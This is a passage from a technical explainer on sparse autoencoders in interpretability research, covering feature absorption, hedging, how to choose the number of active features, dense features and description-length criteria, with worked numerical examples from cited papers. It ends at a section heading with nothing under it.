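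The score is based on embedding similarity rather than human judgement, and the embeddings come from the same model that the SAE is decomposing. If the model's embeddings of two kinds of image are similar but a person would see the images as different, a feature that mixes them can still score well. A second measure partly addresses this by using ImageNet's labels to calculate the share of each feature's activating images that belong to the most common class among them. For the ViT with k = 32, the average share was 24% for plain TopK, 38% with off-support L1 and 31% with the ratio. But this measure gives a low score to a clear feature for stripes or snow, because they occur in many classes.

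### Applying the Hoyer measure to a feature's inputs

Off-support L1 seems to help by changing which inputs activate a feature, a property of columns in the table of codes. Some researchers penalize the columns directly. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, train a relative of the SAE whose features respond to products of neuron activations instead of weighted sums. They take one feature's activations on all *n* tokens in a batch and compute

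(L1/L2 − 1) / (√n − 1)

The penalty for each feature is 1 minus the Hoyer measure of its activations across tokens. It is 0 if the feature is active on a single token and 1 if it is equally active on all of them. The training loss sums this penalty over all features, so it favors features that respond to a narrow range of inputs. Penalties such as L1 can drive all of a feature's activations to zero, which kills the feature. Dooms and Gauderis chose a ratio to avoid this problem, because shrinking all the activations by the same factor doesn't change the ratio.

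Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, learn an offset for each feature and subtract it before computing the ratio. Without ReLU, a feature's activation can stay near a nonzero constant on most tokens. Subtracting the offset allows such a feature to count as sparse if its activation departs from that constant on only a few tokens.

A column penalty is closer to how a person judges a feature, but like the entropy of a feature's word associations, it doesn't take into account what the inputs have in common. In the invented SAE from the first table, feature A has a penalty of 0.33, which would stay the same if its activation moved from "Lima" to "Friday". The penalty also doesn't limit how many features fire on the same token, so a reader might get a long explanation made of narrow features.

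### Changing the reconstruction error instead

Even the best sparsity penalty can't recover concepts that the reconstruction target hides. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with three concepts stored in two neurons. The first concept has its own neuron, while the other two share the second neuron and push its value in opposite directions. If the concepts have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the neurons hold 0.5 and 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. An SAE whose directions match the concepts perfectly then produces the code [0.5, 0.2, 0], in which the second concept, actually the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third doesn't appear at all.

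This example has no L1 penalty. The shrinkage comes from interference between concepts, a second cause that replacing L1 doesn't remove. Neither part of the usual loss reveals the problem, because the reconstruction is perfect and the count is lower than the true number of concepts. Cui and colleagues prove that, in their model of superposition, the problem disappears as concepts become so rare that two almost never occur together.

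For other cases they propose a weighted SAE, which multiplies each neuron's reconstruction error by a weight γᵢ before squaring and adding up:

loss = Σᵢ γᵢ² (aᵢ − âᵢ)²

Cui and colleagues give smaller weights to neurons that mix many concepts, so that training concentrates on the parts of the input where concepts interfere less. Nobody knows in advance how mixed each neuron is, so they use variance as an easily computed indicator and treat high variance as a sign of a single concept.

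They tested the method on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M, using TopK SAEs with k = 32. One language model described each feature from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict whether further texts would activate it. With the stronger of two weightings, these predictions became more accurate in every layer, and average accuracy rose from 76.1% to 79.8%. As in the experiments by Jacquier and colleagues, the features became clearer by an automatic measure while the limit on the active count stayed the same.

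## Checking whether a low count has distorted the features

Pressure for a low count can make features worse. An SAE can activate one fewer feature by leaving gaps in what a general feature responds to. If it is limited to a few features at a time, it can also reduce its reconstruction error by blending concepts that should have separate features. This damage doesn't show up in the count or the reconstruction error, and both may improve.

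### How a general feature acquires gaps

Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" by perpendicular unit vectors s and t. Ignoring everything else the model represents, its activation is s for a word like "sample" and s + t for "short", since "short" also starts with S. Two different dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly.

| Dictionary | First direction | Second direction | Code for "sample" | Code for "short" |
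|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | s | t | [1, 0] | [1, 1] |
| Absorbed | s | s + t | [1, 0] | [0, 1] |

The second dictionary needs only one active feature for "short". L1 also favours it because, once both directions have length 1, the code for "short" has an L1 of 1.41 instead of 2. A TopK SAE benefits too, because it can use the freed slot for another feature. *C²R* (2026) proves that L1 and TopK both favour this outcome when the reconstructions are equally good.

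*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named the effect "feature absorption" because the specific feature absorbs the general feature's direction. A negative encoder weight creates the gap. If the first feature's encoder weights are s − t, its activation is 1 on "sample" and 0 on "short".

One experiment reproduced absorption with four artificial concepts, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the concepts were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rare concepts appeared only together with the common one, the common concept's feature stopped firing whenever the rare one was present. Since the average count is the sum of the firing frequencies, this lowers it from 0.40 to 0.35, a drop equal to the rare concept's frequency.

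An absorbed feature fails this reference's test of understanding. A reader who looks at its activations sees only words that start with S, describes it as a feature for such words, and wrongly predicts that it will fire on "short". Looking at more activations doesn't help, because the words it misses never appear among them.

### The first-letter experiments

Spelling suits a test of absorption because the right answer is always known. Chanin and colleagues prompted the language model Gemma-2-2B to give the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a probe (a simple classifier) on the model's activations and the right answers. They then found the SAE feature whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe's. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

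No SAE matched the probes. In one SAE with an average count of 59, the feature for S reached an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short", where a feature for variants of that word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe as the S feature's direction. But the "short" feature was about five times as strong on "short", so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

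The researchers checked whether the model relied on that contribution by switching off features one at a time and measuring how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. That effect almost vanished when they removed the part of the feature's direction that matched the probe before switching the feature off, so the information about the letter S was inside the "short" feature.

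They also measured how often this happens. Their absorption rate is the share, among tokens the probe classifies correctly, where none of the main features for the letter fires and one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, clearly has the largest effect. The rate rose with fewer active features and with wider dictionaries. It is probably an underestimate, since it misses cases where the main feature fires weakly or several features share the absorbed direction. The metric can't be used after layer 17 of the model's 26, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a later token. Absorption also appeared in L1 and TopK SAEs for smaller models.

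The count also affected the kind of mistake. Letter features in SAEs with low counts rarely fired on the wrong letter but missed many words with the right one, and high counts produced the reverse. The best balance between the two kinds of mistake was at counts of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, though it varied by letter. Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimal count from these results.

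### What nested dictionaries changed

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective to discourage absorption. A Matryoshka SAE is a set of nested dictionaries. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activations alone, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions.

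Suppose the feature for S is in the smallest dictionary and the feature for "short" is in a larger one. If the S feature doesn't activate on "short", the smallest dictionary can't represent the S at all, so the gap now increases that dictionary's error.

At an average count of 40 active features on Gemma-2-2B, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE also reduced feature splitting, the division of one concept among several narrower features, using an average of one feature per letter instead of three. Because the two SAEs had the same count, comparing counts would not have revealed the tenfold difference in absorption. Comparing reconstruction would have favored the SAE with more absorption, since the BatchTopK SAE explained 72% of the variance in the activations and the Matryoshka SAE explained 70%. The Matryoshka SAE's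 nested losses made training take about 50% longer.

But the inner dictionaries are small, and small dictionaries have a different fault. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single feature on two artificial concepts, the second of which occurred only together with the first. The feature's direction included the second concept at about a quarter of the first's weight. This mixing, which they call hedging, comes from the reconstruction error, because representing two concepts imperfectly can give a lower error than representing one perfectly. Raising the L1 penalty didn't remove it. In SAEs for real models, the number of active features affected hedging much less than the dictionary's width did. Hedging fell sharply as the dictionary widened but was still present at 65,536 features.

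Hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general feature's encoder weights, while absorption subtracts some. *Feature Hedging* therefore proposes weighting the nested losses so that the two effects partly cancel. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each inner dictionary about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several measures compared with both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs, but hedging and absorption both remained. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) instead disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the training text, which also reduced absorption.

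Specific features can disappear too. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when a penalty on the count makes one general feature cheaper than several specific ones. Suppose an input involves apples, bananas and pears, and the direction for each is a shared "fruit" direction of length 1 plus its own part of length 0.5. Three specific features cost 3λ and leave no error. One fruit feature costs λ and leaves an error of 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The fruit feature is cheaper once λ exceeds 0.375. For *k* specific concepts whose own parts have length α, the threshold is

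λ = α²k / (k − 1)

They also call this absorption, although here the general feature replaces the specific ones. In their artificial data, trained TopK SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionary kept a general feature alongside the specific ones, a mixture the formula doesn't cover.

### A toy model with a known count

Both forms of absorption need a hierarchy, in which one concept implies another. But in *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found with artificial data that correlation between concepts is enough to distort the features when the limit on active features is too tight. They call the average number of concepts present in an input the true count.

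One experiment used five concepts whose directions were at right angles. Each was present in 40% of inputs, so the true average count was 2. One concept was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with a count of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE started from the correct dictionary and was trained with a count of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK limits only the average. Training moved it away from the correct dictionary, and the features for the other four concepts each took on some of the first concept. When the correlation was negative, they took on a negative amount instead. In a language model, this could give a feature for French poetry a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

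The main experiment used 50 concepts at right angles in a space of 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them. Their base probabilities fell evenly from 0.345 to 0.05, and the true count was 11. The base probabilities add up to only 9.9, so the concepts must in practice occur slightly more often than those probabilities. The SAEs had 50 features, one for each concept.

| Count used in training | What the SAE learned |
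|---|---|
| 5 | Every feature mixed several concepts, and those for frequent concepts were the worst |
| 11 | All 50 concepts, correctly |
| 18 | Many correct features, but others that mixed concepts |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then compared the SAE trained at a count of 5 with one they had built from the 50 correct directions and limited to the same count. On 100,000 samples, the mean squared error was 2.73 for the trained SAE and 4.88 for the correct dictionary. The incorrect dictionary was therefore not a failure of training, since it met the training objective much better than the correct one did.

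### Why training leaves the correct dictionary

A small case from their proof shows how mixing two concepts in one feature can lower the error. Suppose 40% of inputs contain only concept A, 40% contain A and B, and 20% contain neither. Each concept has a strength of 1 when present, and the SAE may activate only one feature per input. With the correct directions, the SAE misses B whenever both concepts are present, so its average squared error is 0.4. Changing A's feature to a mixture of 0.6 A and 0.4 B, scaled to length 1, gives an error of 0.308 on inputs with A alone and 0.077 on inputs with both. The average falls to 0.154.

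In this case the SAE could reduce the error to zero by using one feature for A and the other for A + B. This is the absorbed dictionary from the "short" example, so a tight limit can produce absorption even without a penalty.

Their second theorem covers any number of concepts. Tilting the correct dictionary's feature for A slightly towards B gives A + εB, scaled to length 1. On an input that contains both concepts at strength 1, when the limit on active features leaves no room for B's feature, this tilt reduces the error from 1 to (1 − ε)²/(1 + ε²). With ε = 0.1, the reduction is about 0.2, while the tilt adds an error of only about 0.01 on inputs with A alone. Halving the tilt roughly halves the reduction but quarters the added error, so some small tilt always lowers the average error, however rarely B gets left out. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum of the error,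 and training moves away from it even if it starts there.

The theorem assumes that concepts are at right angles, that each feature's encoder weights equal its direction, and that the SAE has no offsets. The last assumption is important. The theorem predicts mixing even between independent concepts, as long as some inputs contain more concepts than the limit allows. But when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the correlations in the five-concept model to zero, the trained SAE did not mix the concepts.

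Offsets probably explain the difference. An SAE can use the offset b to supply the average amount of a missing concept on every input, so tilting a feature helps only if the missing concept is more common than average when that feature fires. In *Feature Hedging*, a one-feature SAE trained on two independent concepts kept its feature clean, and its offset took on 0.2 of the other concept, which was that concept's probability. Offsets would also explain the negative mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's formula multiplies two positive strengths and so always favours tilting towards the other concept, although they attribute the negative mixing to a change of sign in it.

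### How a plot can reject the correct dictionary

Papers that introduce an SAE design usually plot reconstruction error against the active count, with one curve per design, and the design with the lowest curve is ranked best. Ranking designs this way means accepting any reasonably low count as legitimate and assuming that a lower error at the same count means a better SAE.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drew this plot for their 50 concepts. One curve showed SAEs trained at each count, and the other showed the correct dictionary with its directions fixed and only the number of active features changing. The correct dictionary had higher error than the trained SAEs at every count below 11, even though the features of the SAEs trained at counts of 1 and 2 bore little resemblance to any concept. A researcher might therefore discard a training method that always found the true concepts, because it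 would have higher error at these counts.

Parts of the plot are still informative. At the true count, a dictionary that mixes features doesn't reconstruct better than the correct one, and a very high error is a bad sign at any count. But in a real model, nobody knows which part of the plot is reliable. The comparisons in the previous section that found BatchTopK or JumpReLU ahead of TopK on reconstruction show that these designs meet the training objective better, but not that their features are closer to the model's own concepts.

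Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger artificial benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, shows the same pattern. Matryoshka SAEs detected the true concepts best despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but matched the concepts poorly. When the concepts overlapped more, their reconstruction improved further but their features got worse.

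### Looking for the right count in a real model

A language model doesn't come with a list of its concepts, so its true count has to be estimated indirectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the similarity between feature directions. If many features have each taken on some of the same concept, their directions become more alike. Two features that would otherwise be at right angles, and that each contain 0.3 of a third concept, have a cosine similarity of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The check averages the size of this similarity, ignoring its sign, over all pairs of features:

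c = average of |cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)|

For the 50 concepts, this average was lowest at a count of 11. It was lowest at roughly the same count when the researchers squeezed the concepts into 40 dimensions, which made them overlap. The directions in a real SAE always overlap somewhat, so a single value means little, but it is useful to compare values across SAEs trained at different counts.

They trained such a series of BatchTopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on Gemma-2-2B and on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The Llama curve had a clear minimum. The curve for layer 5 of Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range of counts, but similarity rose steeply when the count was reduced far enough. In both models, the steep rise began just below a count of about 200. Classifiers that each used only a few features were most accurate at about the same count, across more than 100 classification tasks. For layer 12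 of Gemma, they estimated the right count to be 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they looked up had counts below 100.

The agreement with the classification tasks is the best evidence that the check works outside artificial data, since those tasks don't depend on similarity between directions. But the tasks only measure usefulness for classification, and in the first-letter experiments on the same language model, the best counts were much lower, from 25 to 100. The first-letter experiments tested one feature at a time on a narrow kind of concept, while the classification tasks combined features over many topics. The SAEs also came from different training runs. Until someone runs both tests on the same SAEs, a count of 200 is a reasonable estimate rather than an established value.

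### Is there a true count at all?

Even in the toy model, the right count depends on the width of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 features on the 50 concepts, the best count was about 7.6, the average number present among the 25 most frequent concepts. Even at that count, the features contained some of the concepts that had no feature of their own. In *SynthSAEBench*, where the SAEs have a quarter as many features as there are concepts, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a count of 25 worked well for most designs, although the true count is 34. A real model may contain far more concepts than any SAE has features, so the right count depends on the dictionary's width as well as on the model.

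A single count may also not suit every feature. On Gemma-2-2B, the SAE's directions looked cleaner by one measure at a count of 750 than at 200, but at 750 some features also responded strongly to many inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the count was too low for some features and too high for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each feature, did better than BatchTopK at high counts. In the toy model, the JumpReLU SAEs' counts stayed near the true value over a wide range of penalties.

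The assumption that concepts lie roughly at right angles is harder to defend. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that contextual correlations in language models lead to dictionaries whose directions are very similar to one another. If "Paris" and "France" really have similar directions in the model, a correct dictionary should reproduce that similarity, and choosing the count with the lowest average similarity would penalize the dictionary for doing so.

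Some concepts may not have a single direction. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers concepts that occupy several dimensions, where an SAE can use many features for a single concept. The days of the week, for example, might be arranged in a circle. The number of features active on "Tuesday" would then depend on how the SAE divides the circle, and there would be no correct number.

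These objections weaken the claim that there is an exact correct count more than they weaken the warning about low counts. An SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing concepts whenever it must leave out something that its active features could partly supply. This doesn't require concept directions to be at right angles or the number of concepts to be definite. A well-chosen count also doesn't guarantee good features. The 50 concepts in the experiment were correlated but formed no hierarchy, so the experiment doesn't test whether the right count would prevent absorption.

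### Frequent features that carry real information

Aiming for a low count also discourages features that fire often, since these add the most to the average count. Researchers have often suspected that these "dense" features are artefacts of training. Sun and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B.

Researchers took the dense features of one SAE, removed everything along their directions from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of rarer features, the new SAE did learn dense features. So the dense features depend on something in the activations and aren't produced by training alone.

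Many SAE features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Since a feature's activation can't be negative, an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If one or the other fires on 80% of tokens, the pair adds 0.8 to the average number of active features per token while describing a single quantity.

Sun and colleagues identified several roles for dense features. Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text, which is information a model needs at every token. Others mark parts of speech or raise the probability of tokens with a particular first letter. One pair closely tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token, and removing the pair's direction from the activations changes that uncertainty.

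A feature can have a useful role and still be hard to interpret. Some dense features seem to follow whatever the current text is about. In one text, a pair of these features switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer, and in another between healthcare and a press conference. The researchers strengthened such features while the model wrote, then had a language model judge which feature's examples the result resembled. The judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A fixed description of these features therefore wouldn't predict where they fire.

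Deleting dense features is therefore a poor way to lower the count, because it would remove information the model uses all the time. Dense features may also be the first to become distorted when the count is too low, since the features for frequent concepts were the most distorted in the toy model.

### Signs that the count is wrong

Checking whether an SAE's count is right requires training several SAEs of the same width at different counts and comparing them for the signs below.

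| What to compare | Count too low | Count too high |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between directions | Rises steeply as the count falls | Rises slowly, or hardly at all with JumpReLU |
| How strongly arbitrary inputs align with feature directions | Widely spread around zero, both positive and negative | Also widely spread; at moderately high counts, a separate group of strong alignments |
| A feature used to detect a known concept | Misses many cases | Raises many false alarms |
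| Classifiers that use a few features | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls, more so with BatchTopK |

Starting with a high count is safer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50 concepts while gradually moving the count to 11. An SAE that started at 20 ended with the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong ones after the count reached 11. Raising the count on a finished SAE may therefore not fix its features.

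Missed cases need a closer look because either a low count or a wide dictionary can cause them. If a feature for S does not activate on "short", one can check which features do, and whether any of their directions contain part of the S direction. If any does, the cause is absorption, and a nested dictionary may help more than a higher count.

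## Comparing dictionaries by description length

The checks in the previous section compare SAEs of the same width. The count is a poor guide across widths, because a wider dictionary can usually reach the same reconstruction error with fewer active features. At the extreme, preferring low counts favors the unlimited dictionary that only catalogues the data. Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed the best-developed alternative in 2024. Among SAEs that reconstruct equally well, they prefer the one with the shortest description length, which is the number of bits needed to send its codes.

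Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe the difference using terms from the philosophy of science. The number of active features measures parsimony, or how many things an explanation mentions, while description length measures conciseness, or how much information is needed to state it.

### What it costs to send a code

Suppose a sender has a language model's activations for many tokens, and a receiver wants to know them to within a tolerated error. The sender transmits the SAE's decoder once and then a code for each token. With enough tokens, the decoder accounts for a negligible share of the bits sent.

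For each active feature, the receiver needs to know which feature it is and how strong it is. Singling out one feature from a dictionary of width *m* takes log₂ m bits. If stating its strength takes B bits, then

description length ≤ active count × (B + log₂ m)

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this bound to an SAE for the language model GPT-2 that has 25,000 features, 65 of which are active on an average token. They set B to 7, enough to distinguish 128 levels of strength. Since log₂ 25,000 is 14.6, each active feature takes 21.6 bits and each token takes 1,405. Sending GPT-2's 768 raw activations at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. They acknowledge that the comparison favors the SAE, because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance.

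They also consider a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible input. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the texts were 128 tokens long, so this dictionary would have 50,257¹²⁸ features, with one active at a time. The paper gives the dictionary's description length as 13,993 bits, but the bound gives 2,006 bits, with 1,999 for naming the feature and 7 for its strength. When a reader asked about the figure online, the researchers replied that they had multiplied 1,999 by 7. They added that even 1,999 bits is more than the SAE's 1,405.

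The conclusion still holds, but by a much smaller margin. With the corrected figure, the catalogue of inputs needs far fewer bits than the raw activations, and it would also need fewer than an SAE of the same width with 93 active features. A better reason to reject the catalogue is the number of bits needed to describe its decoder, which the calculation leaves out. Because the catalogue needs a new feature for every new input, that number never becomes negligible, however many tokens the sender transmits.

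### How the bound differs from the count

If width and precision are fixed, the bound is a constant multiple of the active count, so the two rank SAEs identically. Otherwise the rankings can differ, but the bound grows slowly with width. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary to 50,000 features adds one bit per active feature, which still lowers the bound if the count falls from 65 to 62. Halving the count would offset the added bits from a dictionary about three million times as wide.

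The exact description length differs from the count in another way. A sender who knows how often each feature fires can use short messages for common events and longer ones for rare events. Ignoring strength, the average cost per token of a feature that fires with probability p is then its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A feature that fires on half of all tokens takes 1 bit per token to encode, and one that fires on a thousandth of them takes 0.0114 bits. The frequent feature adds 500 times as much to the count as the rare one, but only 88 times as many bits. Description length therefore penalizes the dense features discussed in the previous section less than the count does.

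Using frequencies also shortens the code. If all 25,000 features in the GPT-2 example fired equally often, the length would fall from 1,405 bits to about 1,107, and uneven frequencies would reduce it further.

### Understanding each feature alone

A short message can describe activations without explaining them. For example, a receiver who has GPT-2 could recompute all its activations from the text alone. Sending the text takes only 15.6 bits per token, which is fewer than any SAE needs.

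Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such messages with a second requirement, which they call independent additivity. The explanation of a whole code has to be approximately the sum of the explanations of its features:

e(f₁, f₂, …, fₘ) ≈ e(f₁) + e(f₂) + … + e(fₘ)

For descriptions in words, adding means putting them side by side. Their example is "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball", which together make "the big blue bouncy ball". An ordinary SAE decoder satisfies the mathematical part of this requirement, because each feature adds its own vector to the reconstruction regardless of the other features. A more complicated decoder might compress the activations further, but a reader could no longer tell what one feature contributes without checking the rest. Even with an ordinary decoder, the features' meanings may not add up as neatly as their vectors, just as "toy" and "elephant" together don't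 describe an elephant.

Independent additivity also determines how to calculate description length. If each feature has to make sense alone, the sender must encode it alone, so the total is the sum of the separate entropies. The sender can't save bits when two features tend to fire together, so encoding them takes more bits than the information they jointly carry. Among dictionaries that convey the same information, the one whose features depend least on each other therefore gives the shortest description.

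### When a feature for "both" is worth having

Feature splitting is common in wider SAEs. Some splits introduce a useful distinction, but others are wasteful, such as those that produce dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. Either kind can lower the number of active features, so we can't use that number to tell them apart.

Ayonrinde and colleagues show this with two concepts, A and B, each either present or absent. One dictionary has one feature for each concept. The other has three features, one each for A without B, B without A, and both together. The two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. The table applies their formulas to concepts that each occur on 10% of tokens.

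| How often A and B occur together | Count, two features | Count, three features | Length, two features | Length, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 bits | 0.954 bits |
| 2.5% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.938 bits | 0.937 bits |
| 8% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 bits | 0.685 bits |

In every row, the count is lower with three features. If the concepts are independent, however, the extra feature makes the code longer, so the two-feature dictionary is better by description length. The three-feature code becomes shorter once about a quarter of A's occurrences coincide with B. When A and B occur together 8% of the time, the two-feature code uses 0.938 bits where a joint code would need 0.680, and the three-feature code recovers nearly all of the difference.

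A reader might not want the third feature in the last row. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, imagine a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort as long as the two things appear together, but it is a poor basis for talking about trees. In the three-feature dictionary, the feature that looks like A also fires only when B is absent, which is the kind of gap that absorption creates.

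Hierarchies raise the same problem. Suppose 25% of tokens involve an animal and 5% involve a bird. The first code below is how an ordinary SAE would represent the two concepts without gaps. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the second and third codes.

| Features | Count | Length |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", each sent separately | 0.30 | 1.098 bits |
| "Animal other than a bird" and "bird" | 0.25 | 1.008 bits |
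| "Animal", then "bird" only if "animal" is active | 0.30 | 0.992 bits |

The third code is the shortest, and it keeps a general feature for animals. But it requires a decoder arranged as a tree, in which a specific feature can be active only if its general feature is. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that a reader can still understand each tree separately, and they suggest building SAEs this way. An ordinary SAE can use only the first two codes. Of these, the code whose animal feature has a gap for birds has both the shorter description length and the lower count of active features, and this gap is absorption. Switching from the count to description length therefore doesn't prevent absorption unless the SAE's design changes too.

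### Two explanations with the same count and error

Description length can also distinguish between codes that have the same reconstruction error and the same number of active features. For example, if three features have unit-length directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the activations to explain are (1, 1), then the codes [1, 1, 0] and [1.75, 0, 1.25] both reconstruct the activations perfectly with two active features. The two explanations would be equivalent if the three features were described perfectly, but real descriptions are imperfect, so the two codes might lead a reader to quite different conclusions.

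This is the incoherence argument against standard SAEs. If the only criteria are the number of active features and reconstruction error, they don't determine which explanation is correct. One could add a third criterion, but the candidates can rank the codes differently. For example, the sum of activations is lower for the first code (2 against 3), while the effective number of features is slightly lower for the second.

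The bound doesn't break the tie either, because it depends only on the count, the width and the precision. The exact length can, because a strength that a feature often takes needs fewer bits to send than a rare one. If the first feature has a strength of 1 on half the tokens where it fires and 1.75 on one in 32, sending the 1 takes 1 bit and sending the 1.75 takes 5 bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list uniqueness as one of three problems that description length solved for SAEs, along with unwanted feature splitting and the choice of width.

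Description length does not fully solve the uniqueness problem. The number of bits needed to record a strength depends on how often that strength appears in the codes the encoder already produces. If an encoder always chose the second kind of code, 1.75 would be a common strength and would therefore take fewer bits. Description length can be used to compare two complete SAEs, but identifying the correct code for a single token requires assuming an encoder first.

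### Strokes, dots and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their proposal on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with different widths and numbers of active features, and compared those that reached the same mean squared error, 0.0150, on test images. They then rounded the activations as coarsely as possible without noticeably raising the error, which left about 5 bits per active feature. Finally, they calculated each feature's entropy from how often it took each rounded value and added up the entropies.

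Narrow SAEs with many active features had long descriptions because so many feature strengths had to be encoded. Their features were small fragments of digits or, at the extreme, dense patterns. Wide SAEs with few active features also had long descriptions because identifying each active feature took more bits. Their features resembled whole digits from the dataset. SAEs between these extremes had the shortest descriptions, and their features looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

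Choosing the lowest count would have meant choosing the nearly memorized digits, so the two criteria disagree here, and description length gives the more appealing answer. But the researchers judged the features by looking at them, and they valued the strokes because different digits could reuse them. Reusable features aren't necessarily clearer. A reader shown a feature for one style of 7 could probably predict where it fires at least as well as a reader shown a feature for a slanted stroke.

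### Short codes with unclear features

Like the count, description length has the main weakness of not depending on what the features respond to. Shuffling the activations within each column of a table of codes leaves the length unchanged, just as shuffling within each row left the sparsity measures unchanged. Every feature keeps the same set of activation strengths, and therefore the same entropy, but fires on an arbitrary collection of tokens, which only the reconstruction error would show.

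*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), which Ayonrinde later co-wrote, states that "A concise description is not necessarily easy for a human to interpret." It divides the bits an explanation requires into two parts. The representation cost covers describing the parts of a model and how they fit together, and the interpretation cost covers relating those parts to ideas the reader already has.

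Their criterion follows from this division. Compressing a model's description improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits in representation as it adds in interpretation. Saving 50 bits makes the explanation worse if the new parts take 80 more bits to explain. The number of bits needed for interpretation depends on the reader, and Gauderis and colleagues offer no way to measure it. They prove that compression always helps if the code gives shorter messages to representations that are easier to interpret, but designing such a code requires knowing what readers find easy. For existing methods, they rely on the conjecture that the regularities a model uses are mostly ones people can understand.

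In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) show how an efficient code can be hard to interpret. They also treat the SAE as a sender, but measure message length by the number of active features. Since the bound is proportional to this number at a fixed width and precision, their argument also applies to the bound. They measure how mixed the features are by subtracting from 1 the squared cosine similarity between each feature's direction and the nearest true concept, then averaging over the features. A feature that matches one concept scores 0, and an even mixture of two concepts at right angles scores 0.5.

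In the smallest example, an SAE has two features for three concepts, A, B and C, and both features may be active at once. Suppose one feature represents B and the other represents C. Replacing the feature for B with one for "A and B" lowers the error if B occurs with A more often than without it. With the frequencies from the splitting table, the replacement lowers the error when B occurs with A on 8% of tokens and without A on 2%. It raises the error when A and B are independent, because the figures are then 1% and 9%.

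Mencattini and colleagues prove more generally that requiring features to be less mixed never lowers the minimum count achievable at a given error, and can raise it. In artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, stricter limits on mixing raised the count or the error. Their detailed formulas assume concepts at right angles and features that are simple sums of concepts, so they don't predict how much the count or error would rise in a language model.

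### Choosing the precision

The value of B can change which SAE has the shorter description length. Suppose two SAEs reconstruct equally well, but one has 40 active features out of a million and the other has 50 out of 16,384.

| Bits per strength | 40 of 1,000,000 | 50 of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,077 bits | 1,050 bits |
| 12 | 1,277 bits | 1,300 bits |

The narrower SAE has the shorter code at 7 bits of precision, and the wider SAE has the shorter code at 12, because each active feature takes more bits to encode at higher precision, whatever the SAE's width. Rounding until the error begins to rise, as in the MNIST experiment, makes the choice of precision less arbitrary, but the researcher must still decide how much error to tolerate and whether to measure it in the activations or in the language model's predictions.

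Rounding also makes the description length depend on each feature's scale, so directions need equal norms here too. Otherwise, if all features share the same rounding step, making one feature's activations ten times larger and its direction's norm ten times smaller adds about 3.3 bits each time the feature fires.

### What larger models have shown so far

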